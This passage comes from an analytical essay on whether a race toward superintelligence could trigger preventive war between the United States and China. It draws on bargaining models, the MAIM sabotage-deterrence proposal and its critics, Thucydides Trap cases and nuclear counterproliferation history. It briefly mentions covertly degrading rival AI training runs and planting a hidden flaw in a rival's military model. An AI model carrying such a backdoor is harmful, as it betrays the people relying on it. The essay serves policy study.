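| Cost of preventive strategies | k | A missile strike risks a nuclear reply, while hacking risks much less |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | Total, since the rising state always presses its advantage | Britain has less to fear from American AGI than China has |

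The last variable includes the possibility that a rival makes excessive demands without going to war. It explains why most countries would not consider attacking American data centres, however far ahead American AI moved. Delaney notes that the United States might not press its advantage even against China. He distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its holder get its way with negligible loss or effort. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might find that subduing China diverted resources from its own growth, or left some American cities exposed to surviving nuclear weapons.

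Effectiveness matters because an attack on AI projects might only delay them. In the starting example, the declining state's position is worth 0.3 a year. If it expects to lose that from next year, preventing the loss permanently is worth 2.7 today, but delaying it by a year is worth only 0.27. A state would not start a great war for so little, but it might hack a data centre, especially if it hoped to catch up in the extra year. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that some attacks on AI would require the attacker to give up very little. If the attacker gives up little enough, even a small chance of success may justify the attack.

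Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios for preventive attack. In the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they again conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is surprising at first, because the country about to fall behind seems to have more to fear.

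One possible reason, based on the bargaining model, is that the leader is more likely to win and so can accept a costlier war. Suppose a leader's probability of winning would fall from 0.9 today to 0.5 once its rival catches up, and a laggard's would fall from 0.5 today to 0.1 once its rival pulls ahead. Both fall by 0.4, but if δ is 0.9 and the worst possible peace is worth nothing, the leader attacks at any k below 0.8, while the laggard attacks only if k is below 0.4. The leader also has its own AGI to study, while the laggard has to guess what its rival's AGI will do.

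Which side has the higher limit depends on how bad the laggard expects submission to be. If its payoff from submission would be −0.5 a year instead of zero, it would attack at any k below 0.85, slightly above the leader's limit. The case for expecting the leader to attack is therefore strongest if the laggard could tolerate being second, and a laggard that expects conquest might be more likely to attack than the leader.

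In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this to argue against racing. Supporters of an American race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally and put survival first. If so, China would also see an American lead as a threat to its survival, and the race would raise the risk of war. Supporters who reject this conclusion would have to explain what would hold China back. Nuclear deterrence is an obvious candidate, but if it still worked, the American lead might be less decisive than they assume.

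### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly degrading its training runs and later physically damage its data centres. Because each state expects this response, none makes the attempt.

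"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the great powers are already approaching this situation. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The last measure fits Debs and Monteiro's finding that threats of preventive attack keep the peace when investments are visible.

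Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all writing for RAND, object that the threat is not credible. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about its rival's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state might also be able to block an attack if it reached superintelligence first, which would give it a reason to hurry. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

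Mazarr also thinks the analogy with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had much reason to try. MAIM requires each side to leave its AI projects vulnerable to a first strike and to keep threatening to strike the other's.

Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford had earlier criticised the proposal. Delaney's later survey sets out arguments on both sides, drawing on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. He notes that AI developers currently concentrate their computing power in relatively few places, where it is fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. Moving it underground or training models across many sites would be slow and expensive, which might give China time to catch up. China might also make the United States unwilling to trust an American model for military work by planting a hidden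 flaw in it, or merely claiming to have done so.

The lack of a clear threshold is harder to answer. The United States could add computing power in steps too small to provoke an attack, much like the five falls of 0.06 in the bargaining model. Delaney's survey offers the counterargument that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more cautious than it would be if incursions always went unpunished. The analogy is imperfect because both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, whereas a government watching a training run, and even the people training the model, may not know what the finished model will be able to do.

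States could also reveal their limits by escalating gradually. Delaney ranks China's options from cyberattacks on training runs, through covert sabotage and assassinations of researchers, to conventional missile strikes and then nuclear strikes. He expects China to start near the low end of this range, which would leave time to negotiate. But the attacks least likely to provoke a war are also the easiest to deny, and the United States would learn nothing about China's limits from an attack it mistook for an equipment failure.

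Deterring the saboteur is also difficult. Mueller warns that a state may not fear retaliation if it expects its attack to stay secret. Retaliation in kind might not deter a country that is losing the race either, because it might gladly accept a loss if the leader loses more. He compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess.

#### Resilience and promises

Mazarr wants the United States and China to renounce attacks on each other's AI development and to make their own AI infrastructure harder to destroy. In a 2026 RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller describe a related strategy, AGI Rideout, which relies on a resilient AI industry and on defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. It does not require the United States to win the AI race or slow it down.

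Dispersing and hardening data centres makes a preventive attack less effective, but it also undermines MAIM by making it harder for anyone to stop a reckless project by force. It is also expensive. Mueller observes that defenders have to pay for most protection up front and that an attacker can still choose a target they left exposed.

A promise of restraint again faces the commitment problem. Delaney suggests a partial solution that earlier great powers did not have. The United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to stop anyone from creating a version without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need to verify that the rule worked and that no secret model lacked it. If China could verify both, the promise would no longer depend entirely on the goodwill of future American leaders.

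### What does a 25 percent chance of MAIM mean?

Delaney estimated how likely the scenario is by breaking it into three premises:

- China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

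Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that such pressures will slow AI development by at least six months and perhaps much longer. But by his definitions, the premises about China already include a six-month delay, and their joint probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is lower because it also requires the United States to give way.

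The United States backs down in every scenario included in the 25 percent, so that figure is not the probability of war. The most relevant scenarios for war are those where China causes the delay and the United States refuses to give way, which have a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. These need not lead to war, because the United States might instead rebuild its data centres underground or retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The 17 percent also leaves out failed attacks that cause no delay, which could still lead to war.

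Threats fit awkwardly into the estimate. If the United States slowed down because it expected sabotage, deterrence would have succeeded without an attack, but the second premise would not strictly hold. Delaney recognises that the premises affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each premise is conditional on those before it, but the result is sensitive to small changes. Lowering every probability by ten percentage points would give 15 percent, and raising each by ten would give 39 percent. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, with no record of similar cases to support them.

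Sabotage could also raise the risk of conflict while lowering the risk of losing control of AI. Delaney points out that someone who thinks developers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause might welcome an enforced slowdown, despite the danger of escalation. Someone more worried about nuclear war might prefer that China did nothing.

### Would more certainty make an attack less likely?

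In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps bases her worry about the uncertain period before AGI on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others may feel less safe, especially if they cannot tell defence from preparation for an attack. AI makes this worse because developers keep much of their progress in private code and data. Kreps wants rivals to be able to follow that progress through indicators such as published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She hopes that AGI might later help by simulating how each side would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

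She admits that a country may end up at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides, so both have a reason to hide. Openness would also mainly prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding, but in the bargaining model, a state can attack even when both sides know exactly what is coming.

Mueller is more concerned with leaders' beliefs about AGI. In an earlier RAND paper, from July 2025, he argued that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but leaders might also hesitate to take great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is.

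The earlier example shows when each effect dominates. The state attacks if it thinks there is more than a 26 percent chance that its rival's project will cause the fall of 0.30. Suppose it puts the chance at 20 percent and its estimates are accurate. Without further information, it does not attack. If inspectors could establish the truth, they would find a real threat in one case out of five, and the state would attack in that case. If the state instead starts at 40 percent, it attacks without inspections, but with them it would attack in only two cases out of five. Better information therefore makes an attack less likely when suspicion is already high, but it can make one more likely when leaders are inclined to wait.

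Inspections could do more good if they began before the rising state had committed itself to the project. Knowing that its rival could see what it was doing, the rising state might slow down to avoid an attack. Debs and Monteiro found that peace prevails in this situation. Kreps's proposal is more promising at that stage than in the final months of a race, when a clear view of the rising state's progress might only confirm to its rival that it has no time left.

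Few leaders now seem to hold the beliefs that would make an attack attractive. Mazarr says that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. They do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. This could change if leaders came to expect a single, dramatic threshold.

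In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash's finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and considers what this means for people who advise governments. Advisers who explain how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare for it, but they could also persuade leaders that a rival's project is worth attacking.

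## How often have shifts of power between great powers led to war?

Under the conditions the bargaining model describes, a large, rapid shift in power could make war worthwhile. The historical record shows how often states have faced such shifts and how often they fought. Scholars have studied this record systematically since the 1950s, but they still disagree about which side is more likely to attack and whether equal or unequal power is more dangerous.

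### Three theories

In his power transition theory of 1958, A. F. K. Organski argued that one dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself and its friends. He thought war was most likely when a rising challenger that dislikes this order comes close to matching the dominant state's power. His followers put parity at 80 percent of that power. A challenger content with the order has little reason to fight, however strong it becomes.

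The theory is less clear about who attacks and when. Jack Levy traces the problem in his contribution to DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XII-2*, a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Steve Chan. Organski had only a few cases from the 1930s and thought the challenger attacked before it caught up. He and Jacek Kugler then examined more wars for *The War Ledger* (1980) and concluded that the challenger attacked after overtaking the dominant state. By 2000, other researchers in the same tradition were again reporting that the danger peaks before the overtaking. Levy points out that a challenger has good reason to wait, because it will probably lose if it attacks early. The dominant state can foresee this and may attack while it is still ahead.

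Balance-of-power theory holds that rough equality between states keeps the peace, because none can expect an easy victory, and that a state that becomes much stronger than its neighbours will exploit them unless they unite against it.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that dominant military powers start major wars when they expect to decline steeply. A weaker state may be declining just as fast, but it can seldom hope to win a war against several great powers. It has a better chance if it has only one other great power to defeat.

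Suppose the leading state has 100 units of power and its nearest rival has 70. The predicted effect of a sudden jump in power differs between theories and depends on which state makes the jump.

| Theory | The leader jumps from 100 to 150 | The rival jumps from 70 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | Less danger, since the rival drops from 70 to 47 percent of the leader's power | More danger if the rival dislikes the existing order |
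| Balance of power | More danger, since the leader may exploit its advantage | Danger from the rival once it is well ahead |
| Copeland | Little danger from the leader, which is rising; the rival might attack if there are only two great powers | The leader may attack beforehand if it expects the jump |

Better AI could make the United States much stronger than China, or a Chinese breakthrough could leave the United States behind. Both would be power shifts, so someone who says that "power shifts cause war" could mean that an American lead is dangerous or that it is reassuring.

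Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* describes another route to war, in which a state believes it has acquired a new technology before its enemy and will therefore win quickly. The examples include Germany's railways and weapons in 1914, American helicopters and bombers in Vietnam, and precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. In most of them the expected easy victory turned into a long war, so the aggressor needed only to believe in its advantage. However, all the examples are wars, so they leave out states that acquired a promising new weapon and stayed at peace.

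### Sixteen rivalries and twelve wars

The best-known count comes from Graham Allison of Harvard. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies his book *Destined for War* (2017), lists sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. The name comes from Thucydides's remark that the rise of Athens, and Sparta's fear of it, made war inevitable.

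Allison's team first searched broad histories of international politics for accounts of competition between rising and ruling powers. They then compared these accounts with leading works on each case and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle major disagreements. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the cause under study is a rapid shift in the balance of power, and the outcome is a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. The team tried to include every case since 1500, which would avoid an unrepresentative sample. But historians write more about rivalries that ended in catastrophe than about those that faded away, so a list drawn from their books may leave out peaceful cases.

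Allison's list of cases has also changed. MacDougall (2017), in a review of *Destined for War*, notes that between 2012 and 2014 Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases. A later version had 12 wars in 16 cases, and then one peaceful case replaced another. The project's website listed 14 more candidates, of which 7 led to war.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, says that if the method were sound, the original count of 12 wars in 16 rivalries would let us be over 95 percent confident, by a conventional test, that such rivalries usually lead to war. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 16 tosses only about 4 percent of the time. Adding the 14 candidates makes the count 19 in 30, which no longer passes the test, because a fair coin does at least that well about 10 percent of the time. Hanania argues that Allison's definitions are too vague to settle whether the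 extra cases belong on the list. Allison sets no time limit for a "rapid shift", for example, so it could take two years or several decades.

The test also treats the cases as independent, which they are not. The Hapsburgs appear in three of them, and the Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars.

Hanania also argues that other factors may explain the wars. Allison selected countries that were already rivals, which Hanania compares to watching the most aggressive people in a bar to find out whether strong people fight. Nuclear weapons, satellite imagery and much greater wealth have also changed the world since 1500. In the enlarged list, only one of the seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century led to war. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, likewise objects to the selection of cases and the measurement of power.

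An even larger gap is that Allison's cases include no comparison group of similar rivals whose relative power stayed the same, so we can't tell from them how much the shifts contributed to war. If 75 percent of such rivals also went to war, the shifts would have made no difference. If 25 percent did, and the other assumptions behind Tian and Pearl's formulas held, two-thirds of the wars that followed a shift would not have happened without it.

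They are more informative about necessity. A standard data set lists 95 wars between states since 1816, and only six meet the project's criteria. Many of the others involved small countries, but Chan also lists numerous great-power wars without a power transition. Organski and Kugler had claimed that a transition was necessary for war between the strongest states. Levy agrees with Chan that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, but adds that it could still make war much more likely.

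Allison's cases support the conclusion that rivals have often fought during large shifts in power and have sometimes avoided war. He went further in *The Atlantic*, writing that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China was more likely than not. The cases don't support that stronger claim, and Allison has conceded that they are too few to establish laws.

### Measuring what leaders expected

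A count of completed power transitions can miss preventive wars, because a successful preventive war stops the transition. Researchers who want to test whether leaders went to war to prevent a shift in power therefore need to know what those leaders expected beforehand.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that a state was more likely to start a war against another state whose chance of winning a future war was expected to increase. This is better evidence for the preventive motive than Allison's count, because the study measures expected shifts separately from wars and includes pairs of states that did not fight.

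The result is still consistent with a very low risk of war, because a shift that doubled a tiny chance of war would still seldom lead to one. Forecasts based on past data also predict trends better than breakthroughs.

In the simplified bargaining model, only the expected loss from a shift matters. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) uses a different model and finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. If so, an unlikely AI breakthrough would be more worrying than its expected effect suggests. The paper's historical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, tests a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

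The claim about extreme shifts would be difficult to test in the same way. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". A data set covering two centuries can therefore contain many wars and small changes in power but very few changes like the one people expect from an intelligence explosion.

### Five cases

These cases vary in speed and outcome. They are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to estimate how often power shifts lead to war, but they help separate the effect of a sudden shift from the effects of other conditions that might lead to war.

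| Case | How sudden | Real or believed | What else was present | War? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1913–14 | About four years, with warning | Real rearmament, uncertain result | Opposing alliances, a Balkan crisis, German plans for a quick victory | Yes |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Months | Real | Japan's war in China, its need for imported oil | Yes |
| Britain and the United States, around 1900 | Decades | Real | Threats to Britain nearer home, no local ally against the Americans | No |
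| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Little over a year to build | Real, though smaller for whole fleets than for single ships | An existing naval race | Not over the ship |
| Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–61 | Sputnik came as a sudden shock | Real satellite, imaginary missile gap | Nuclear weapons on both sides | No |

#### Germany fears Russia

In 1913 Russia announced a plan to enlarge its army, which observers expected to outnumber Germany's by three to one by 1917. French money was also paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks, while German war plans allowed six weeks for this. Germany intended to defeat France before turning east, which would not work if the Russian army arrived too soon.

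The Belfer Center reports that many German leaders favoured a preventive war while they could still win. This fits Copeland's theory well, since Germany was the strongest military power on the continent and expected to decline. Levy summarises the preventive motive as "better now than later", which requires leaders to be confident about fighting now as well as afraid of fighting later. The overconfidence that Brookings describes and the fear of Russia could therefore both have pushed Germany towards war.

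They may not have been equally important. Freedman (2017), in his review of *Destined for War*, says only that fear of Russia's rise might have been a factor. He traces the First World War to the quarrel between Austria and Serbia, which Germany and Russia mismanaged.

#### Japan runs short of oil

In August 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan imported almost all its oil and was fighting a long war in China, so every month of waiting would leave its forces weaker. Congress had also voted in 1940 to enlarge the American navy by about 70 percent. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

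Of the five cases, this one best supports the claim that a shift measured in months is dangerous, but a political decision caused the shift, not a breakthrough. Japan could have kept its access to oil by giving up some of its conquests, but its leaders believed their regime could not survive without those conquests. In the bargaining model's terms, they expected peace to be worth less to them than a war they might well lose.

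Japan's 1941 attack on the United States is hard to classify. Allison lists Japan as the rising power and the United States as the ruling one, yet Japan attacked because its leaders expected to lose strength. The attack also fits Copeland's theory poorly, because the theory is about dominant states that fear decline, and Japan was the weaker country.

#### Britain makes room for the United States

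The American economy was larger than Britain's by the early 1870s and larger than the whole British Empire's by 1916. The American navy almost tripled in tonnage between 1900 and 1910. In 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, thought war with the United States was a real possibility. In 1904 the head of the Royal Navy told his civilian superior that Britain would inevitably lose such a war and that preparing for one was a waste of time.

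Britain gave way to the United States in disputes over territory, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal. It faced more pressing threats elsewhere and had no potential ally near the United States. Salisbury later regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it might have limited American power. Britain's leaders therefore felt the need for preventive action only after the opportunity had passed.

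This case shows that one great power overtaking another is not sufficient for war. It is weaker evidence about sudden shifts, because Britain had decades to adjust and could make concessions one at a time.

#### HMS *Dreadnought* resets the naval race

Britain built HMS *Dreadnought* in little over a year and completed it in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. This jump in capability also made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships. Germany's first such ship entered service in 1909, almost three years after Britain's.

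Admiral John Fisher, who championed the *Dreadnought*, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king dismissed the idea. Britain instead outbuilt Germany and moved closer to France and Russia. The *Dreadnought* made the naval race more expensive but did not start it, since Germany had begun expanding its navy in the 1890s. According to Freedman, the race was over before July 1914.

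A better weapon does not automatically change the balance between whole armed forces, and the *Dreadnought* even reduced the value of Britain's existing lead. AI could have a similar effect if a new training method made an older, more expensive stock of models less useful. But the analogy fails if an AI breakthrough, unlike a battleship, can help the country that reaches it first make the next one sooner.

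#### The missile gap that did not exist

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about mass-producing missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead.

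Fear of a missile gap led the United States to spend more on missiles, science and space, but not to launch a preventive attack, even though it still had a large advantage in bombers. This is some evidence that believing a rival has jumped ahead is not sufficient for war. The evidence is weaker because President Eisenhower, who would have ordered any attack, doubted that the gap existed.

Nuclear weapons make the Cold War even harder to interpret, because they coincided with other conditions that may have kept it from becoming a direct war. The Belfer Center notes that most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction, while others emphasise distance, reconnaissance or rules that the two sides came to accept.

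### Would another spark have served in 1914?

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo. Five weeks later, most of Europe's great powers were at war. The assassination was the trigger, but historians disagree about whether another crisis would have started much the same war if the archduke had lived.

Some people attribute the First World War to lasting conditions rather than to the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. Germany feared Russia's growth, Austria feared Serbia, and the alliances could turn a local quarrel into a continental one. According to the Belfer Center, Germany's rivalries with Britain and Russia were the main reason the war spread. Those who emphasise the assassination can reply that earlier Balkan crises, in 1908–09 and 1912–13, had not led to a general war. Franz Ferdinand had also argued against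 attacking Serbia, and his death gave Austria a grievance that other crises might not have provided.

Whether the assassination was necessary for a general war depends partly on how long the dangerous conditions would have lasted. If Europe had otherwise faced one serious crisis a year until 1917, each with a one-in-five chance of starting a general war, the chance of war in those three years would have been 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The assassination would then have been necessary for a general war by 1917 in about half of the possible histories. If Russia's rearmament had made Germany more cautious after 1917, a few years without a trigger might have prevented the war altogether. Freedman thinks that waiting would have made war even riskier in the next crisis, which could have restrained Germany or made the eventual war worse.

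Part of the disagreement arises because some explanations address when the war began and others address why it spread. The assassination helps explain why war came in the summer of 1914 rather than in 1912, but not why a quarrel between Austria and Serbia drew in France and Britain. Explaining that requires the alliances and the fear of shifting power.

The American Interest's *The Future of War* (2017) describes a story, published in a British journal in 1892, about a future European war that begins with an attempt to assassinate a Prince Ferdinand in the Balkans. The trigger was remarkably close to that of the First World War, but the story had Britain and Germany fighting together against France and Russia. The actual alliances were different, partly because of Germany's naval expansion.

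If war followed the release of a powerful AI model, the release might explain the war's timing but little else. To show that the war would not have happened without the jump in capability, historians would need evidence that the next crisis over Taiwan, or the next cyberattack, would not have led to war anyway.

### Shifts measured in months

Most of the shifts in Allison's list took decades, but a few were much faster. The Belfer Center says the balance between Portugal and Spain changed "almost overnight" after Columbus reached the Americas in 1492. Portugal was rumoured in Spain to be preparing a fleet, and war seemed likely, but the two countries divided the new lands by treaty in 1494. Both were short of money and remembered an inconclusive war in the 1470s. The pope could also threaten either king with excommunication, which gave both a reason to settle, whereas no outside authority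 has similar power over the United States and China.

Another sudden shift did end in war. In 1519 the electors of the Holy Roman Empire chose King Charles of Spain as emperor, which threatened to surround France with his territories. Francis I of France immediately predicted war with Charles, and within two years Francis's allies invaded Charles's lands. Copeland considers this a preventive war.

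Germany's rearmament in the 1930s was slower but still fast for a great power. In 1933 Britain and France together spent twice as much on defence as Germany, but by 1937 Germany was spending twice as much as the two combined. Neither country attacked while they still had the advantage, partly because Britain's leaders wrongly thought Hitler only wanted to undo the peace settlement of 1919. A large, rapid and visible shift in power can fail to provoke a preventive war if the threatened states misjudge their rival's intentions.

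These cases show that a sudden shift in power is not sufficient for war, although great powers have reacted violently to some shifts. They are not a basis for estimating how likely a shift in AI capability is to lead to war. No side in these cases gained an advantage that could speed up its own further progress, as an intelligence explosion might, and the only pair in which both sides had nuclear weapons fought no direct war.

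Rendall and colleagues give other reasons why states might not repeat the older pattern. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have never dealt with anything like it, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and its leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

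Time to prepare matters too. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the oil embargo, but its navy had begun planning the operation earlier that year. German generals had been refining their war plan for years before 1914. A government that learned of a rival's AI breakthrough three weeks in advance would have to rely on plans it already had, and might find a cyberattack far easier to organise than a war.

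## What did states do when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons programmes are probably the closest historical parallel to an expected jump in AI. A state with a bomb is much more dangerous to attack than one without, and its rivals can often tell in advance that it will get one. Reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, so a raid on them might delay the bomb. In the bargaining model, these conditions make an attack attractive.

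Katzke and Futerman think the argument for racing to superintelligence depends on this parallel. If AI improved a country's armed forces only gradually, other countries could develop their own systems and stay roughly level.

### Where the parallel fails

Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, so having them sets AI apart less than it may seem. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, points out that India used a civilian research reactor from Canada for its first nuclear test, in 1974, and that France built at least 63 bombs with plutonium from power plants. But bombing an enrichment plant does little damage to a country's economy, whereas bombing a data centre that trains new models could also cut off a service used by millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from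 civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That would be a change, since the companies that now train the most advanced models also sell them to the public.

AI progress is also harder to observe than progress toward a nuclear weapon. Enriching uranium takes large amounts of specialised equipment, and other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. There is no comparable signal that a model has become dangerous.

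The most important difference between AI models and nuclear weapons may be that models can be copied. If a raid destroys a country's enriched uranium, the country has to enrich more, but if a raid destroys a data center, copies of the model may survive elsewhere. A country that is falling behind can also steal the model instead of bombing the data center, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium to build the bomb.

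Leaders may have overestimated how much power a rival would gain from nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann cites an analysis of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at blackmailing their adversaries. A lead in AI might be easier to exploit, since it could improve weapons that states are more willing to use than nuclear ones.

### Who attacks, and whom?

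Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included authorising an attack that never took place and asking another country to help with one. They found that states were more likely to attack a country, or consider attacking it, if they had fought it before, if it was highly autocratic, and if its foreign policy interests conflicted with theirs.

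States have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, only a handful of them outside a war already under way. Those he describes hit programmes in Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. He also describes serious plans to attack the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, China and North Korea, which were never carried out. Nobody attacked the programmes of Britain and France, which built nuclear weapons, or Australia, which considered building them. Israel did not attack Algeria's programme either, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

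The wartime raids are weak evidence that nuclear programmes cause attacks. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, but it was also bombing other economic and industrial targets, so it might have attacked the plant even if it had not been nuclear.

In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics, neither the prospect of retaliation nor of international condemnation deterred attacks. This is surprising, because officials have given both as reasons for holding back. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that officials feared condemnation. He also says the United States did not attack North Korea's facilities in 1994 partly because the toll of a war would have been too high. The two countries instead made a deal, which held for a time.

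Fear of retaliation might not stop leaders from considering an attack but might stop them from carrying it out, which would reconcile these findings. The statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they don't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack on American or Chinese data centres.

### Waiting until the last moment

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can see only part of a rival's progress towards a nuclear bomb. Unless the two make a deal, the state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. It may fail to detect the last step before its rival has the bomb, or it may attack a programme that was not close to producing one.

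An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why waiting can make sense. Suppose a raid would cost the watching state 20 and always work, while a rival's bomb would cost it 50. It thinks the programme has a 40 percent chance of getting close to a bomb, and a 90 percent chance of being noticed if it does. If the state attacks only after noticing, its average cost is

0.4 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) = 9.2

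That is less than the loss of 20 from attacking now. But if the programme had a 90 percent chance of getting close, and the state had only an even chance of noticing, the average loss from waiting would be 31.5, so the state would do better to attack immediately. If governments find AI projects harder to follow than nuclear ones, they may have a stronger reason to attack early, when they also know least about whether the project will succeed.

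Bas and Coe found that estimates of a programme's progress explained most real disputes between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also concluded that better monitoring could encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012), which contains an earlier version of their model, suggests that a state might also start a programme because it may be able to demand more for giving it up once it has made progress.

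In Bas and Coe's model, there is no war after the rival gets the bomb. They prove in an appendix that the other state then demands as much as the rival will concede without fighting, and the rival accepts. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a nuclear programme gives other states both time and a reason to fight before it is complete, and their statistical analysis of conflicts across many countries supports this.

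If a state waits until the threat is obvious, its rival may already have several plants and a stock of material, and one raid may no longer be enough. The invented example leaves out this drawback. The raids that have delayed nuclear programmes came well before a bomb was imminent.

### Great powers that held back

#### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons. President Truman's government did not adopt this policy. It did not know where the main Soviet nuclear facilities were, and in mid-1948 it had only about fifty bombs. In May 1949 an American military study concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not force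 the Soviet Union to surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. American officials continued to debate whether to attack. According to the lecture notes *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), American planners thought the Soviet Union would attack only when it could destroy the hundred largest American cities. They assumed that half its bombs would reach their targets, so it would need 200, which they expected it to have by mid-1954. Some officials wanted to attack before then, but Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, refused, and the Soviet programme was not delayed.

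#### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so this was a smaller shift than getting a first bomb would have been. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the missiles hardly changed the military balance, while the U.S. military chiefs thought they changed it a great deal.

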